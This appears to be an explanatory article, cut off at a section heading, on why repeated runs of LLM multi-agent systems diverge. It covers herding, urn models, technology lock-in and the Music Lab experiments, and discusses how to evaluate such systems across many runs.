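# Why Repeated Runs of the Same Multi-Agent System Diverge, and How to Evaluate Such Systems

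## What it means for identical runs to diverge

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work together and can each see at least part of what the others have done. Two runs of the same system can have different outcomes even when the model, instructions and options are the same.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots, played a long line of music fans. Each fan chose four titles from a list of 48 songs, read the lyrics, and recommended any number of the four or none. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one, and in most runs the next fan saw the counts before choosing. Each run started with all counts at zero and had no contact with the others. In one run, "Neon Garden" might get a few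 early recommendations and finish first, while in another, "Broken Clock" might do so. Both songs are on the real list, but these outcomes are hypothetical.

Each of those fans is an AI agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a loop: it plans, calls tools, observes the results, updates its state and repeats. The loop in the song experiment is about as short as possible, because the agent's turn ends after two prompts. A multi-agent system consists of several agents and a way to pass information between them, such as messages, a shared database or, in the song experiment, a column of numbers.

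A run is one complete history of the system from its starting state. Replicate runs have the same agents, instructions, options and settings, and differ only by chance. The song experiment is based on the design of Music Lab, an earlier study with people in parallel song markets, in which each run is called a "world".

### Where chance gets in

Some of the difference between two runs comes from local randomness, which starts inside a single step. Its most obvious source is the way a language model generates text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

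Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves. The probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. Given the same complaint, the agent therefore does something other than look up the order about 36 times in 100. Each move returns different information, and the next step starts from that information.

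A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 there is no draw, because the software takes the token with the highest score. The output can still vary between runs, which surprises many people. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), traces the main cause to rounding. Computers hold numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A busy server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control.

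These differences are in the last digits of the token scores. They matter when two tokens are almost tied, because a last-bit difference can then change which token is chosen (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that even a single coding agent can score differently from run to run at temperature 0.

Using several agents adds more sources of variation between runs. The order of turns may be random. If agents work at the same time, a short delay can decide whether one of them reads a shared note before or after another changes it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists a case in which agents search for a plan in parallel, and differences in timing leave them with conflicting records of which branches they have explored. In the song experiment, each agent also had a persona,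 with an age, a country and favourite genres, so chance affects which persona goes first.

### What feedback does with it

If the agents never saw each other's choices, this noise would matter much less. Some agents would pick one song by chance and others another, but these random differences would mostly cancel out, and two groups of a thousand would give each song a similar total.

Feedback, in which agents' choices become the information that later agents act on, can keep small differences from cancelling out. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) study committees of AI agents that discuss a policy question. They describe such a committee as a feedback system that can "amplify as well as average out small differences".

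The effect of a small difference between runs depends on how later agents respond to it. Suppose one committee member, through an unlucky draw, writes that a policy is expensive when it would usually have written that the policy is affordable. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, write that later agents may ignore the altered text, repair it, repeat it, or use it when they form a preference. Feedback damps the difference if the agents ignore or repair the text, and preserves it if they repeat the text. If one agent after another builds on the text, the committee may vote the other way.

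The noise in each agent is a poor predictor of the spread between runs. Erratic agents can produce steady totals, and nearly deterministic agents can produce quite different outcomes from one run to the next. This is also why *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends studying these systems through their interactions over time, since each agent's decisions depend on the messages and events that came before.

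### Two songs and one count

The remaining terms are easier to follow with only two songs. Agents arrive one at a time and each picks either "Neon Garden" or "Broken Clock".

Before showing agents how many others picked each option, it helps to run them without any view of others' choices. This run is an independent baseline, and the share of agents that pick an option in it is that option's intrinsic appeal. For example, if 60% pick "Neon Garden" and 40% pick "Broken Clock", their intrinsic appeal is 60% and 40%. Intrinsic appeal measures only what these agents choose on their own, not the quality of the options. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) use a similar control for discussions in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They pair each group run with a solo run in which the same agents see only their own earlier replies.

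The agents can now see the count. When one song is ahead, each agent picks the leader half the time and otherwise chooses as it would have alone. When the songs are tied, it always chooses as it would have alone. The next agent therefore picks "Neon Garden" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 when that song leads and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 when it trails. The influence curve shows how the probability that the next agent picks an option depends on that option's current share. Here the curve is flat at 0.3 for shares below one half and flat at 0.8 for shares above it.

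The first agent sees a tie and has a 40% chance of picking "Broken Clock". If it does, the run has an early anchor, a choice or small lead near the start that later agents can see and respond to. The second agent now has a 70% chance of picking "Broken Clock", compared with 40% if it couldn't see the count. The lead can still disappear, but this becomes less likely as the lead grows. Each new choice can also move the title's share by less than the one before, from at most about nine percentage points after ten choices to about a tenth of a point after a thousand.

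Runs in which "Broken Clock" stays ahead settle near 70% for "Broken Clock", and runs in which "Neon Garden" stays ahead settle near 80% for "Neon Garden". These two stable outcomes are the system's end states. The "Broken Clock" outcome is a case of lock-in, a lasting majority for the option with less intrinsic appeal. The system shows path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the rules.

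How often does the less appealing song win? The example is simple enough to work out. If "Neon Garden" is ahead by one, the chance that it ever loses the lead is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. For "Broken Clock" the same chance is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Losing the lead means a tie, and a tie puts the contest back where it began. Writing *P* for the probability that "Neon Garden" ends up ahead,

*P* = 0.6 × (3/4 + *P*/4) + 0.4 × (3/7) × *P*,

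which gives *P* = 63/95, or about 66%. "Broken Clock" wins roughly one run in three.

A system with feedback can also have only one end state. This happens if everything stays the same, except that an agent who looks at the count copies one earlier pick, chosen at random, instead of following the leader. If *x* is the current share of "Neon Garden", the next agent picks that song with probability 0.3 + 0.5*x*, so the influence curve is a straight line. If "Broken Clock" takes eight of the first ten picks, "Neon Garden" has a share of 20%, but the next agent picks it with probability 40%. Its share therefore tends to rise until the share and the probability match at 60%, which is the song's intrinsic appeal. This movement back toward the intrinsic appeal is called self-correction.

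Agents respond to the count half the time in both versions, but the shape of the influence curve differs. The strength of the response also matters. If agents followed the leader only one time in ten, a trailing "Neon Garden" would still get 0.9 × 60% = 54% of new picks, enough to overtake eventually. Under this rule, "Broken Clock" can lock in only if agents follow the leader more than one time in six.

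### Why a thousand agents are not a thousand observations

An evaluator who doesn't know this runs the follow-the-leader version once with 1,000 agents, and 300 of them choose "Neon Garden". The textbook margin of error for 1,000 independent choices is about three percentage points, so the evaluator reports a share between 27% and 33%, even though a second run will come out near 80% two times out of three.

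The formula failed because the choices were not independent. Almost every agent saw the same leader when it chose. Using 10,000 agents would shrink the margin of error to about one point, but the estimate would still describe only one run. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) argue in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* that the independent unit for statistics is the run, because agents in one run share an evolving history and affect each other's outcomes. Fadel and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every agent in a group holds the same position and polling all of them reveals no more than polling one.

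More runs would fix the evaluator's problem, provided that the report does not reduce them to an average. Over many runs, the average share of "Neon Garden" is about 63%, but hardly any long run ends near that figure. The important quantity is the between-run variance, which measures how much the outcome varies from one run to another. Adding agents within each run need not reduce it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which studies a simulated online forum, similarly treats variability between runs as something to characterise rather than average out.

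A single large run can still be useful. In the self-correcting version, long runs all end near 60%, so one of them would be a good guide to the rest. But we cannot tell from a single total which kind of system produced it.

### Replaying a run and repeating it

Researchers often control randomness by fixing a seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator. The same seed gives the same series of draws. Hydari and Iqbal show that text sampling becomes exactly repeatable if the seed, the model, the input, the software and the numerical conditions all match.

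Being able to repeat a run exactly is very useful for finding faults. If a system breaks down at step 400, a programmer wants to watch step 400 again, so *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) requires that two runs with the same seed produce the same sequence of events during debugging. Exact repetition is also easy to get wrong with language models. In the market simulation of *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), the recorded seed fixed the starting conditions and the order of action but did not control the model's sampling, so two runs with the same seed could still differ.

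However, even a perfect replay shows only one history. If "Broken Clock" won a run, it will win every time we replay that run with the same seed. Even after a hundred replays, we couldn't tell that "Neon Garden" wins two runs in three. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai write that "exact replay answers a limited question", namely whether this starting state leads to the same transcript again.

Replication means running the same set-up again with new random draws. For conventional computer simulations of interacting agents, *Enhancing Computational Efficiency in NetLogo* (2026), a guide to one popular simulation tool, recommends giving every run a different random seed tied to its run number. The runs then play out differently, and anyone can replay any of them later.

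Switching off all randomness does not solve the problem either. A fully deterministic system runs the same way every time it starts from exactly the same point, but rewording the task changes the starting point and could change the result. Shimao and colleagues therefore test their committees both by rerunning the identical task and by changing its wording while keeping its meaning.

### What the evidence has to settle

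In the two-song example, the influence curve is known, so the rest can be calculated. An evaluator doesn't know the curve for a real group of agents, and so has to check whether the final result follows the early lead or the independent baseline to find out how much of the outcome the early steps determined.

Divergence also makes it less clear what counts as reproducing a result. If one laboratory reports 30% for "Neon Garden" and another gets 80% with the same system, both may have done everything right. A reproduction should then arguably match the two end states and how often each occurs, which neither laboratory can learn from one run.

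With five runs, there is about a 13% chance that all five go to "Neon Garden" and the evaluator never learns that the other ending exists. A rarer ending would be even easier to miss.

It hardly matters if a less appealing song becomes popular. But the less appealing option could be a rule-breaking shortcut that most agents avoid when they work alone. If a thousand agents behave well in one run, that is good evidence about that run. Whether it is also evidence that the system is safe depends on whether the system has another end state, and on how likely a few early choices are to lead there.

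## The Pólya urn: how the first draws fix the final share

The Pólya urn is about the simplest system in which early choices influence later ones, and it can be solved by hand. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Here each draw represents an agent's choice and the urn's contents represent the popularity count, so red could be "Neon Garden" and black "Broken Clock".

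### A steady average and a random ending

Suppose the urn holds six red balls and four black ones. The next draw is red with probability 0.6, which raises the red share to 7/11, and black with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 6/11. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is 6.6/11, or 60% again. The same is true for any mix of balls, so the average share of red over many runs stays at its starting value.

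In a single run that starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw moves the red share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. The first two draws are both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both black with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. After three draws, the chances of zero, one, two and three reds are 1/4 each.

After any number of draws *n*, every possible number of reds is equally likely. Any particular sequence with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever order the colours come in. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing *k* reds in total is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k* from 0 to *n*.

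The share in each run also settles down as the draws continue, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. One run might settle at 12% red and another at 71%, and further draws will not bring them together. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of this random limit.

If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the final share of red follows a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1), which is flat when *a* and *b* are both 1. With ten balls of each colour at the start, the density peaks at one half, and the standard deviation of the final share is 11 percentage points, compared with 29 when the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

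### How much the first draws settle

How much of this variation between runs do the first *n* draws account for? The Pólya urn has an exact answer.

Let *s* be the number of balls at the start and *m* the share of red among them. The variance of the final share is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*s* + 1), a standard property of the Beta distribution. Thurner, Corominas-Murtra and Hanel (2017), in *The three faces of entropy for complex systems*, point out that we can treat an urn in the middle of a run as a new Pólya urn that starts with the balls it now holds. After *n* draws, the urn holds *s* + *n* balls, with some red share *x*. Given those draws, the variance of the final share is therefore *x*(1 − *x*)/(*s* + *n* + 1).

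Across runs, *x* has mean *m* and some variance *V*, so the average of *x*(1 − *x*) is *m*(1 − *m*) − *V*. The total variance is the part already present after *n* draws plus the average of the part still to come:

*m*(1 − *m*)/(*s* + 1) = *V* + [*m*(1 − *m*) − *V*]/(*s* + *n* + 1).

Solving for *V* and dividing by the total variance gives *n*/(*n* + *s*). The starting share *m* drops out.

| Draws so far | *s* = 2 | *s* = 20 | *s* = 200 |
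|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 30 | 94% | 60% | 13% |
| 100 | 98% | 83% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |

These are percentages of variance, and they can make the outcome sound more certain than it is. With one ball of each colour at the start, 17% of the variance remains after ten draws, which still corresponds to a typical error of 12 percentage points in the final share. The table's figures are also for an endless run. In a run that stops after *N* draws, the first *n* draws account for a larger fraction of the variance, *n*(*N* + *s*)/(*N*(*n* + *s*)). For example, with *s* = 20, the first 30 draws account for 72% of the variance in a run of 100, compared with 60% in an endless run.

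The formula measures how well the early draws predict the final share, not how much they cause it. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that an urn with one ball of each colour produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a process with no feedback. In that process, someone picks a number *p* at random between 0 and 1 before the run starts, then repeatedly tosses a coin that lands red with probability *p*. No toss affects any other, but the first ten still account for 83% of the variance in the final share because they are good evidence of the value of *p*.

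A strong correlation between early and final shares could mean that early choices influenced later ones, or that the runs differed from the start, for example because of a silent model update between them. Deliberately changing an early choice and letting the run continue can show which. Switching the result of a coin toss doesn't affect later tosses, but in the urn with two starting balls, switching the first draw from black to red raises the expected final share of red by 1/3, and switching the eleventh raises it by 1/13.

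### What the starting balls stand for

A population of AI agents has no balls in it, but *s* still has a meaning. After *n* draws, *k* of them red, the chance that the next is red is (*a* + *k*)/(*s* + *n*), which we can rewrite as

[*s*/(*s* + *n*)] × (*a*/*s*) + [*n*/(*s* + *n*)] × (*k*/*n*).

The fraction *a*/*s* is the probability that an agent picks red with no one to follow, which represents red's intrinsic appeal. The fraction *k*/*n* is red's popularity so far. The agent's probability of picking red is a weighted average of the two, and *s* is the number of earlier choices that count for as much as its own inclination. If *s* is 2, the agents hardly care which option they pick, and popularity has 90% of the weight after 18 choices. If *s* is 20, they have firmer preferences, and popularity doesn't reach 90% until after 180 choices.

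The prominence of the popularity count also matters. If each draw adds five balls rather than one to an urn that started with 20, each choice changes the odds five times as much, and the urn behaves as if *s* were 4. Thurner and colleagues measure reinforcement as the ratio of balls added per draw to starting balls, which is the inverse of *s* and shrinks with every draw. An evaluator who made the counts larger, or put them at the top of the prompt, might lower *s* without changing the agents' preferences.

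The weight on the agent's own inclination goes to zero as choices accumulate. By the thousandth choice, an agent with *s* = 2 almost entirely copies the crowd, so the share does not tend to return to the intrinsic appeal. This is a strong assumption, and many agents probably give their own view some fixed weight however many others have chosen.

### Where runs settle under other influence curves

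Agents may also respond disproportionately to popularity, for instance by ignoring small leads and following large ones. The exact results above do not carry over to such cases, because they rely on a sequence's probability not depending on the order of its draws. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, showed that within a general class of urns only Pólya's has this property, apart from urns in which the draws are independent or all the same colour.

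A more general result covers only where runs can end. Let *f*(*x*) be the influence curve, where *x* is red's current share. *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1980) proved that if *f* is continuous, the share converges with probability 1 to a value at which *f*(*x*) = *x*.

The influence curve plots the probability that the next agent picks red, *f*(*x*), against red's current share, *x*. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and the two values are equal along the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the next agent picks red with a probability higher than red's current share, so the share tends to rise; where the curve is below, the share tends to fall. After *n* choices, the expected change in the share at the next choice is [*f*(*x*) − *x*]/(*n* + 1). The share can settle only where the curve meets the diagonal.

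Some of these meeting points are stable. If the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, going from left to right, a share slightly below the crossing tends to rise and one slightly above it tends to fall, so both return toward the crossing. If the curve passes from below to above, any small departure tends to grow and the crossing is unstable. For a smooth curve, we can distinguish the two cases by comparing its slope at the crossing with the diagonal's slope of 1. Hill and colleagues showed that, if *f* is never exactly 0 or 1, a run has a positive chance of ending at any crossing where the slope is below 1 and no chance of ending where it is above 1.

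A run does not settle at an unstable crossing, though in principle it could balance there like a pencil on its point. Pemantle explains that each choice is partly random, so the share keeps wandering slightly from the crossing, and there is always some chance that the drift carries it away for good.

If the curve has several stable crossings, it does not alone determine which one a given run will approach. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) describes early random fluctuations as selecting one of the possible outcomes.

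In the two-song example, the follow-the-leader curve meets the diagonal at 0.3 and 0.8 and jumps across it at 0.5, while the line for copying one earlier pick meets it only at 0.6. Pólya's curve lies entirely on the diagonal, so nothing pushes the share up or down, and it can settle at any value.

Even a small departure from Pólya's curve changes the long-run shares. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies agents who favor popular options by giving an option that *k* others have chosen a weight of *k* raised to some positive power. With a power of 2, an option with 60% of past choices gets 69% of new ones, and eventually one option gets every further choice. With a power of 1/2, the same option gets only 55% of new choices, and all options tend to equal shares whatever the starting counts.

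### Following the majority of three

Franchini describes a market that shows how a system can go from one end state to two. Each new customer looks at three earlier purchases, chosen at random. With probability *p*, the customer buys the product that the majority of those purchases were for, and otherwise buys the other product.

If red's share is *x*, a sample of three contains three reds with probability *x*³ and exactly two with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*). Red therefore has the majority with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³, and the influence curve is

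*f*(*x*) = 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

The curve always crosses the diagonal at one half, where its slope is 1.5 × (2*p* − 1). This is above 1 if *p* is above 5/6. Below that threshold every run tends to an even split, even if customers go along with the majority they see four times out of five. Above it the even split is unstable, and the curve has two new crossings, both stable, at

*x* = ½ ± ½√[(6*p* − 5)/(2*p* − 1)].

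At *p* = 0.9 the quantity under the root is 0.4/0.8, so the stable shares are about 85% and 15%. The trailing product keeps a minority of customers because one customer in ten goes against the sample. If customers always follow the majority, one product takes the whole market. The shares separate quickly just above the threshold, and at *p* = 0.85 they are already 69% and 31%. If a system's runs all agree, switching to a slightly more conformist model could therefore make them diverge.

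The sample size also matters. If customers look at one earlier purchase instead of three, the influence curve is a straight line with slope 2*p* − 1. It crosses the diagonal only at one half, so the even split is the only end state for any *p* below 1. Copying one person does not magnify a small lead the way a majority vote does.

Franchini also distinguishes runs that start from a few existing choices from runs that start from many. With *p* = 0.9 and ten existing choices, six of them red, either product could still win. With 1,000 existing choices and the same 60% share, red is almost certain to keep its majority, because random fluctuations are too small to push its share below one half. An evaluation that starts from a long history may therefore show far less divergence than one that starts the same system from zero.

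### Runs that agree in theory and differ in practice

Convergence theorems describe infinitely long runs. They are a good guide to a run of 1,000 agents only if convergence is fast enough, and it can be extremely slow.

The self-correcting two-song rule is the case *b* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 of a mixed rule, in which each agent gives weight *b* to the crowd and keeps the rest for its own view:

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *b*)*q* + *bx*,

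where *q* is red's intrinsic appeal. Unlike in Pólya's urn, the weight on the agent's own view stays the same throughout. The line crosses the diagonal only at *q*, so for any *b* below 1 every run converges to *q* and an early lead cannot lock in. Whether it can under the curves of real people is a matter for experiment.

The speed at which the share approaches *q* follows from *f*(*x*) − *x* = (1 − *b*)(*q* − *x*). The next agent's choice therefore multiplies the expected gap between the share and *q* by 1 − (1 − *b*)/(*n* + 1). The product of these factors over successive choices falls roughly as *n* to the power −(1 − *b*), and so does the expected gap.

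A gap of 0.30 after 10 agents shrinks to about 0.03 after 1,000 agents when *b* = 0.5, but only to about 0.19 when *b* = 0.9. Halving the gap at *b* = 0.9 takes 2¹⁰ times as many agents, so a gap seen after 10 agents halves after about 10,000 and halves again after about ten million.

In a more extreme example from Pemantle's survey, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. The share of red still converges to one half, which Pemantle says many people find counterintuitive. But the convergence is too slow to see in any real run. The rule amounts to a straight line with slope 999/1001, so halving an early gap would take around 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws.

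The variation between runs is just as persistent. Under the mixed rule with *b* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, where the first agent chooses unaided, the standard deviation of red's share across runs is 0.29 after 1,000 agents and still 0.15 after a million. A Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour also has a standard deviation of 0.29 after 1,000 draws, and its runs never converge on the same share. Under the gentler two-song rule, the standard deviation after 1,000 agents is about 0.04, compared with about 0.015 if the agents had chosen independently.

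Wide variation between runs is therefore not enough to conclude that the system has several end states. It may have only one, which the runs were too short to reach. This may not matter much for a safety test of fixed length, since users will also see runs of finite length. But it matters for predicting what would happen in longer runs and for deciding whether more agents would help.

Slow convergence can also hide end states that do exist. Suppose red has 60% after 1,000 choices under the majority-of-three rule with *p* = 0.9. Its share is moving toward 85%, but without random fluctuations it would take nearly five million choices to reach even 80%. Someone who stopped at 10,000 would probably report a modest lead and miss the eventual 85%.

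An early leader can stay ahead forever even in a system that corrects itself. In the urns that Gottfried and Grosskinsky study, if the power is between 1/2 and 1, all options tend to equal shares, but the leader changes only a finite number of times. After the last change, one option stays ahead while its lead in share shrinks towards zero. A test that records only which option is ahead at the end would show different winners in different runs, although the options' shares were becoming almost equal in each run.

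### Competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied the same reasoning to markets in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). His model has two new technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer. One type naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. Each buyer picks the technology with the higher payoff at the time and then keeps it. Only the order in which the buyers arrive is random.

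Suppose that two technologies, A and B, each improve as more people adopt them. While they are nearly level, buyers follow their natural preferences, and each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. But if A gets far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the preference of buyers who naturally prefer B. From then on everyone buys A, which improves it further, so B never catches up.

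If each type of buyer switches once the other technology is five buyers ahead, each technology wins half the time, and it takes an average of 25 buyers to decide the winner. If those who like B are less attached to it and switch when A is only two ahead, A wins five times out of seven, after an average of 10 buyers. In either case, the thousands of later buyers don't affect which technology wins.

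The result depends on how adoption affects payoffs. If adoption has no effect, everyone follows their natural preference and the market tends to an even split. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, buyers move to whichever technology is behind and the shares stay close. Arthur calls a process ergodic if two different sequences of small events very probably lead to the same market shares, which here means that replicate runs eventually agree. The market with increasing returns is not ergodic.

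In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the later journal version, Arthur emphasises that the winning path need not be efficient and is hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies. As the 1983 paper explains, the winner's advantage grows with each purchase once the market has locked in, so a small subsidy for the loser has no effect. The same subsidy could have changed the outcome while the two technologies were level. The 1989 paper adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose later can make lock-in worse.

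Arthur's historical examples include the QWERTY keyboard and petrol's victory over steam in cars. Arthur argues that petrol gained a small, temporary lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it as fully. These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it, because nobody can rerun history to count how often, say, steam wins. Testing the idea properly requires parallel markets with the same products and the same kind of buyers.

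### What the urn leaves out

An urn model with two colours and a fixed curve assumes a fixed set of options, so it cannot represent one that appears late and is much better than the others. A team of AI agents writing software may think of a new approach halfway through, which then has to compete with approaches that already have supporters. Some urn models in Franchini's review do add new colours as they run.

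The models also reduce everything an agent knows about the others to one number, the current share. This is reasonable for a list of songs with counts, but much less reasonable for a committee, where agents read each other's reasons and a single good argument can outweigh ten votes. Two committees with the same split may then differ in how likely they are to change it, in which case no single influence curve describes both.

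Finally, no ball leaves the urn, so each choice is permanent. As the total grows, each new choice changes the shares less, which is why they settle. If agents see only the 20 most recent choices, old ones drop out of view and a run can still swing from one majority to the other after thousands of steps. Agents that revise their own choices, as AI agents often do in a discussion, need another mathematical model, because the number of opinions stays the same and a late revision can matter as much as an early one.

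## Music Lab: the same 48 songs in parallel markets

A website can start the same music market many times, which nobody can do with the early car market. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, at Columbia University, did this in 2004 and 2005 with a site called Music Lab. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they tried to explain why hit songs, books and films are many times more successful than average, and why experts still routinely fail to pick them in advance. They suspected that feedback was responsible for both.

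Sales figures from a single market cannot test this idea. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter as an example. Eight publishers rejected the first book, which then sold millions of copies. If someone attributes its success to luck, a fan can reply that the book had what readers wanted and the publishers missed it. If we could rerun history several times from the day of release, a hit in every rerun would point to the book itself, and a hit in only some of them would point to chance.

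### One list of songs, nine markets at a time

Visitors to Music Lab saw a menu of 48 songs. They could click on a song to hear it, rate it from one to five stars, and then choose whether to download it for free. After that they returned to the menu and could try as many other songs as they liked.

The site randomly assigned each new visitor to one of nine worlds. About 20% went to an independent world, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. The other eight worlds received about 10% each, and their menus also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Participants did not know that other worlds existed.

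The team ran this design twice, with 14,341 participants in total. In the first experiment, participants saw the songs in a three-column grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, they saw a single column. The songs were sorted from most to least downloaded in the worlds with download counts, which the team called influence worlds, and in random order in the independent world. Each influence world had about 700 participants, and each independent world had about 1,400.

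Random assignment gave every world a similar mix of tastes. All nine worlds of an experiment ran at the same time, so outside events affected them alike. A song's share of downloads in the independent world measures its intrinsic appeal. The 2006 paper calls this share "quality", but Salganik and Watts later preferred "appeal" because the share reflects the tastes of one group of people.

The songs also had to be unknown, because outside fame would have favoured the same ones in every world. Salganik and colleagues sampled about 200 bands from a music-hosting site and removed any that had toured widely or attracted many page views. They contacted the remaining 133 bands, and 51 agreed to take part. The experiment used 48 songs, the most that fitted legibly on a screen. A college radio DJ and the music editor of a youth website recognised none of them. In a survey, between 10% and 20% of participants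 said they had heard of each of the three leftover bands, but about 14% said the same of "Peter on Fire", a band the team had invented.

Participants were at home and could have told each other about the songs. The researchers discarded data from anyone who had heard about a particular song or band from a friend. They also discarded data on anything a participant did more than two hours after registering. Any conversations they missed would probably have made the worlds more alike, so the experiment may understate how far the worlds diverged.

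### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads are spread within one world. For *S* songs with shares *m*₁ to *m*ₛ, it is the sum of the absolute differences |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| over every ordered pair of songs, divided by 2*S*. For example, if three songs have 60%, 30% and 10% of downloads, their shares differ by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Counting each pair in both orders gives a sum of 2, and dividing by 6 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient would be 0 if all songs had equal shares, and 0.98 if one of 48 songs had all the downloads.

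The researchers used unpredictability, *U*, to see whether the same songs win every time, which the Gini coefficient doesn't measure. *U* compares a song's share of downloads between worlds. Suppose three invented worlds each have 800 downloads, and "Neon Garden" gets 16 in the first, 40 in the second and 88 in the third. Its shares are 2%, 5% and 11%, so the three pairs of worlds differ by 3, 6 and 9 percentage points. The song's own unpredictability is the average difference, 6 points or 0.06, and *U* is the average of this number over all songs. Eight worlds give 28 pairs to compare.

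Values of *U* look small because the average share of each of the 48 songs is about 2%. Even if every world gave all its downloads to a different song, *U* would be 2/48, or about 0.042. Multiplying *U* by 24 gives a more intuitive figure, the average fraction of downloads in one world that would have to move to other songs for its shares to match another world's.

Two worlds would differ somewhat even if nobody saw any counts, because they contain different people. The researchers sent twice as many people to the independent world so that they could measure this difference. They randomly split that world into two halves of about 700, each roughly the size of an influence world, and calculated *U* between them. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

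Splitting would not work for an influence world, because both halves would have seen the same leading songs and would agree closely.

### How far the worlds diverged

Salganik and Watts report the Gini coefficients, and Borghesi and Bouchaud give approximate values of *U* in *Of Songs and Men*. The last column of the table is *U* multiplied by 24.

| What participants saw | Gini coefficient | *U* | Downloads that would have to move |
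|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 0.24 (first experiment), 0.19 (second) | 0.0045 | 11% |
| Counts, songs in random order | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.008 | 19% |
| Counts, songs listed by downloads | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.013 | 31% |

The 11% figure without download counts is about what chance alone would produce. If 48 songs share 1,000 downloads, each gets about 20, and a song's totals in two markets typically differ by about five. That gives a *U* of 0.005.

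Showing the counts made every influence world more unequal than the independent world and the worlds more different from each other. In the first experiment, two randomly chosen influence worlds were more alike than two groups randomly split from the independent world less than one time in 100, and in the second less than one time in 1,000. In a 2008 talk, *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets*, the team described the differences in the first experiment as statistically significant but "of modest magnitude".

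*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) gives the figures for "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky, chosen here only because it is the first song in the data files. In the eight influence worlds of the first experiment, it got 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads. That is 2.8% of all downloads in those worlds, the same as the song's share in the independent world, so on average the displayed download counts seem to have made no difference to this song. Yet it got four times as many downloads in one world as in another. If listeners had chosen independently, the standard deviation of these eight numbers would be about 5, but it is 11.

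Most of this gap came from how many people tried the song. It had 48 listeners in the world where it got 10 downloads and 124 in the world where it got 40. The fraction of listeners who downloaded it differed less, at 21% and 32%. This fits an analysis by Krumme and colleagues, discussed in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021). Krumme's group found that the counts affected which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

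The counts also depended on fewer people than the 700 in each world, because at least half of all participants downloaded nothing. A few enthusiasts could therefore have a large effect early on. In one world of the first experiment, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, and inequality dropped sharply. Inequality then rose again, and the world finished with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, in line with the others. The early downloads were spread across nearly all the songs, so they gave none of them much of a lead.

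### What ranking the songs added

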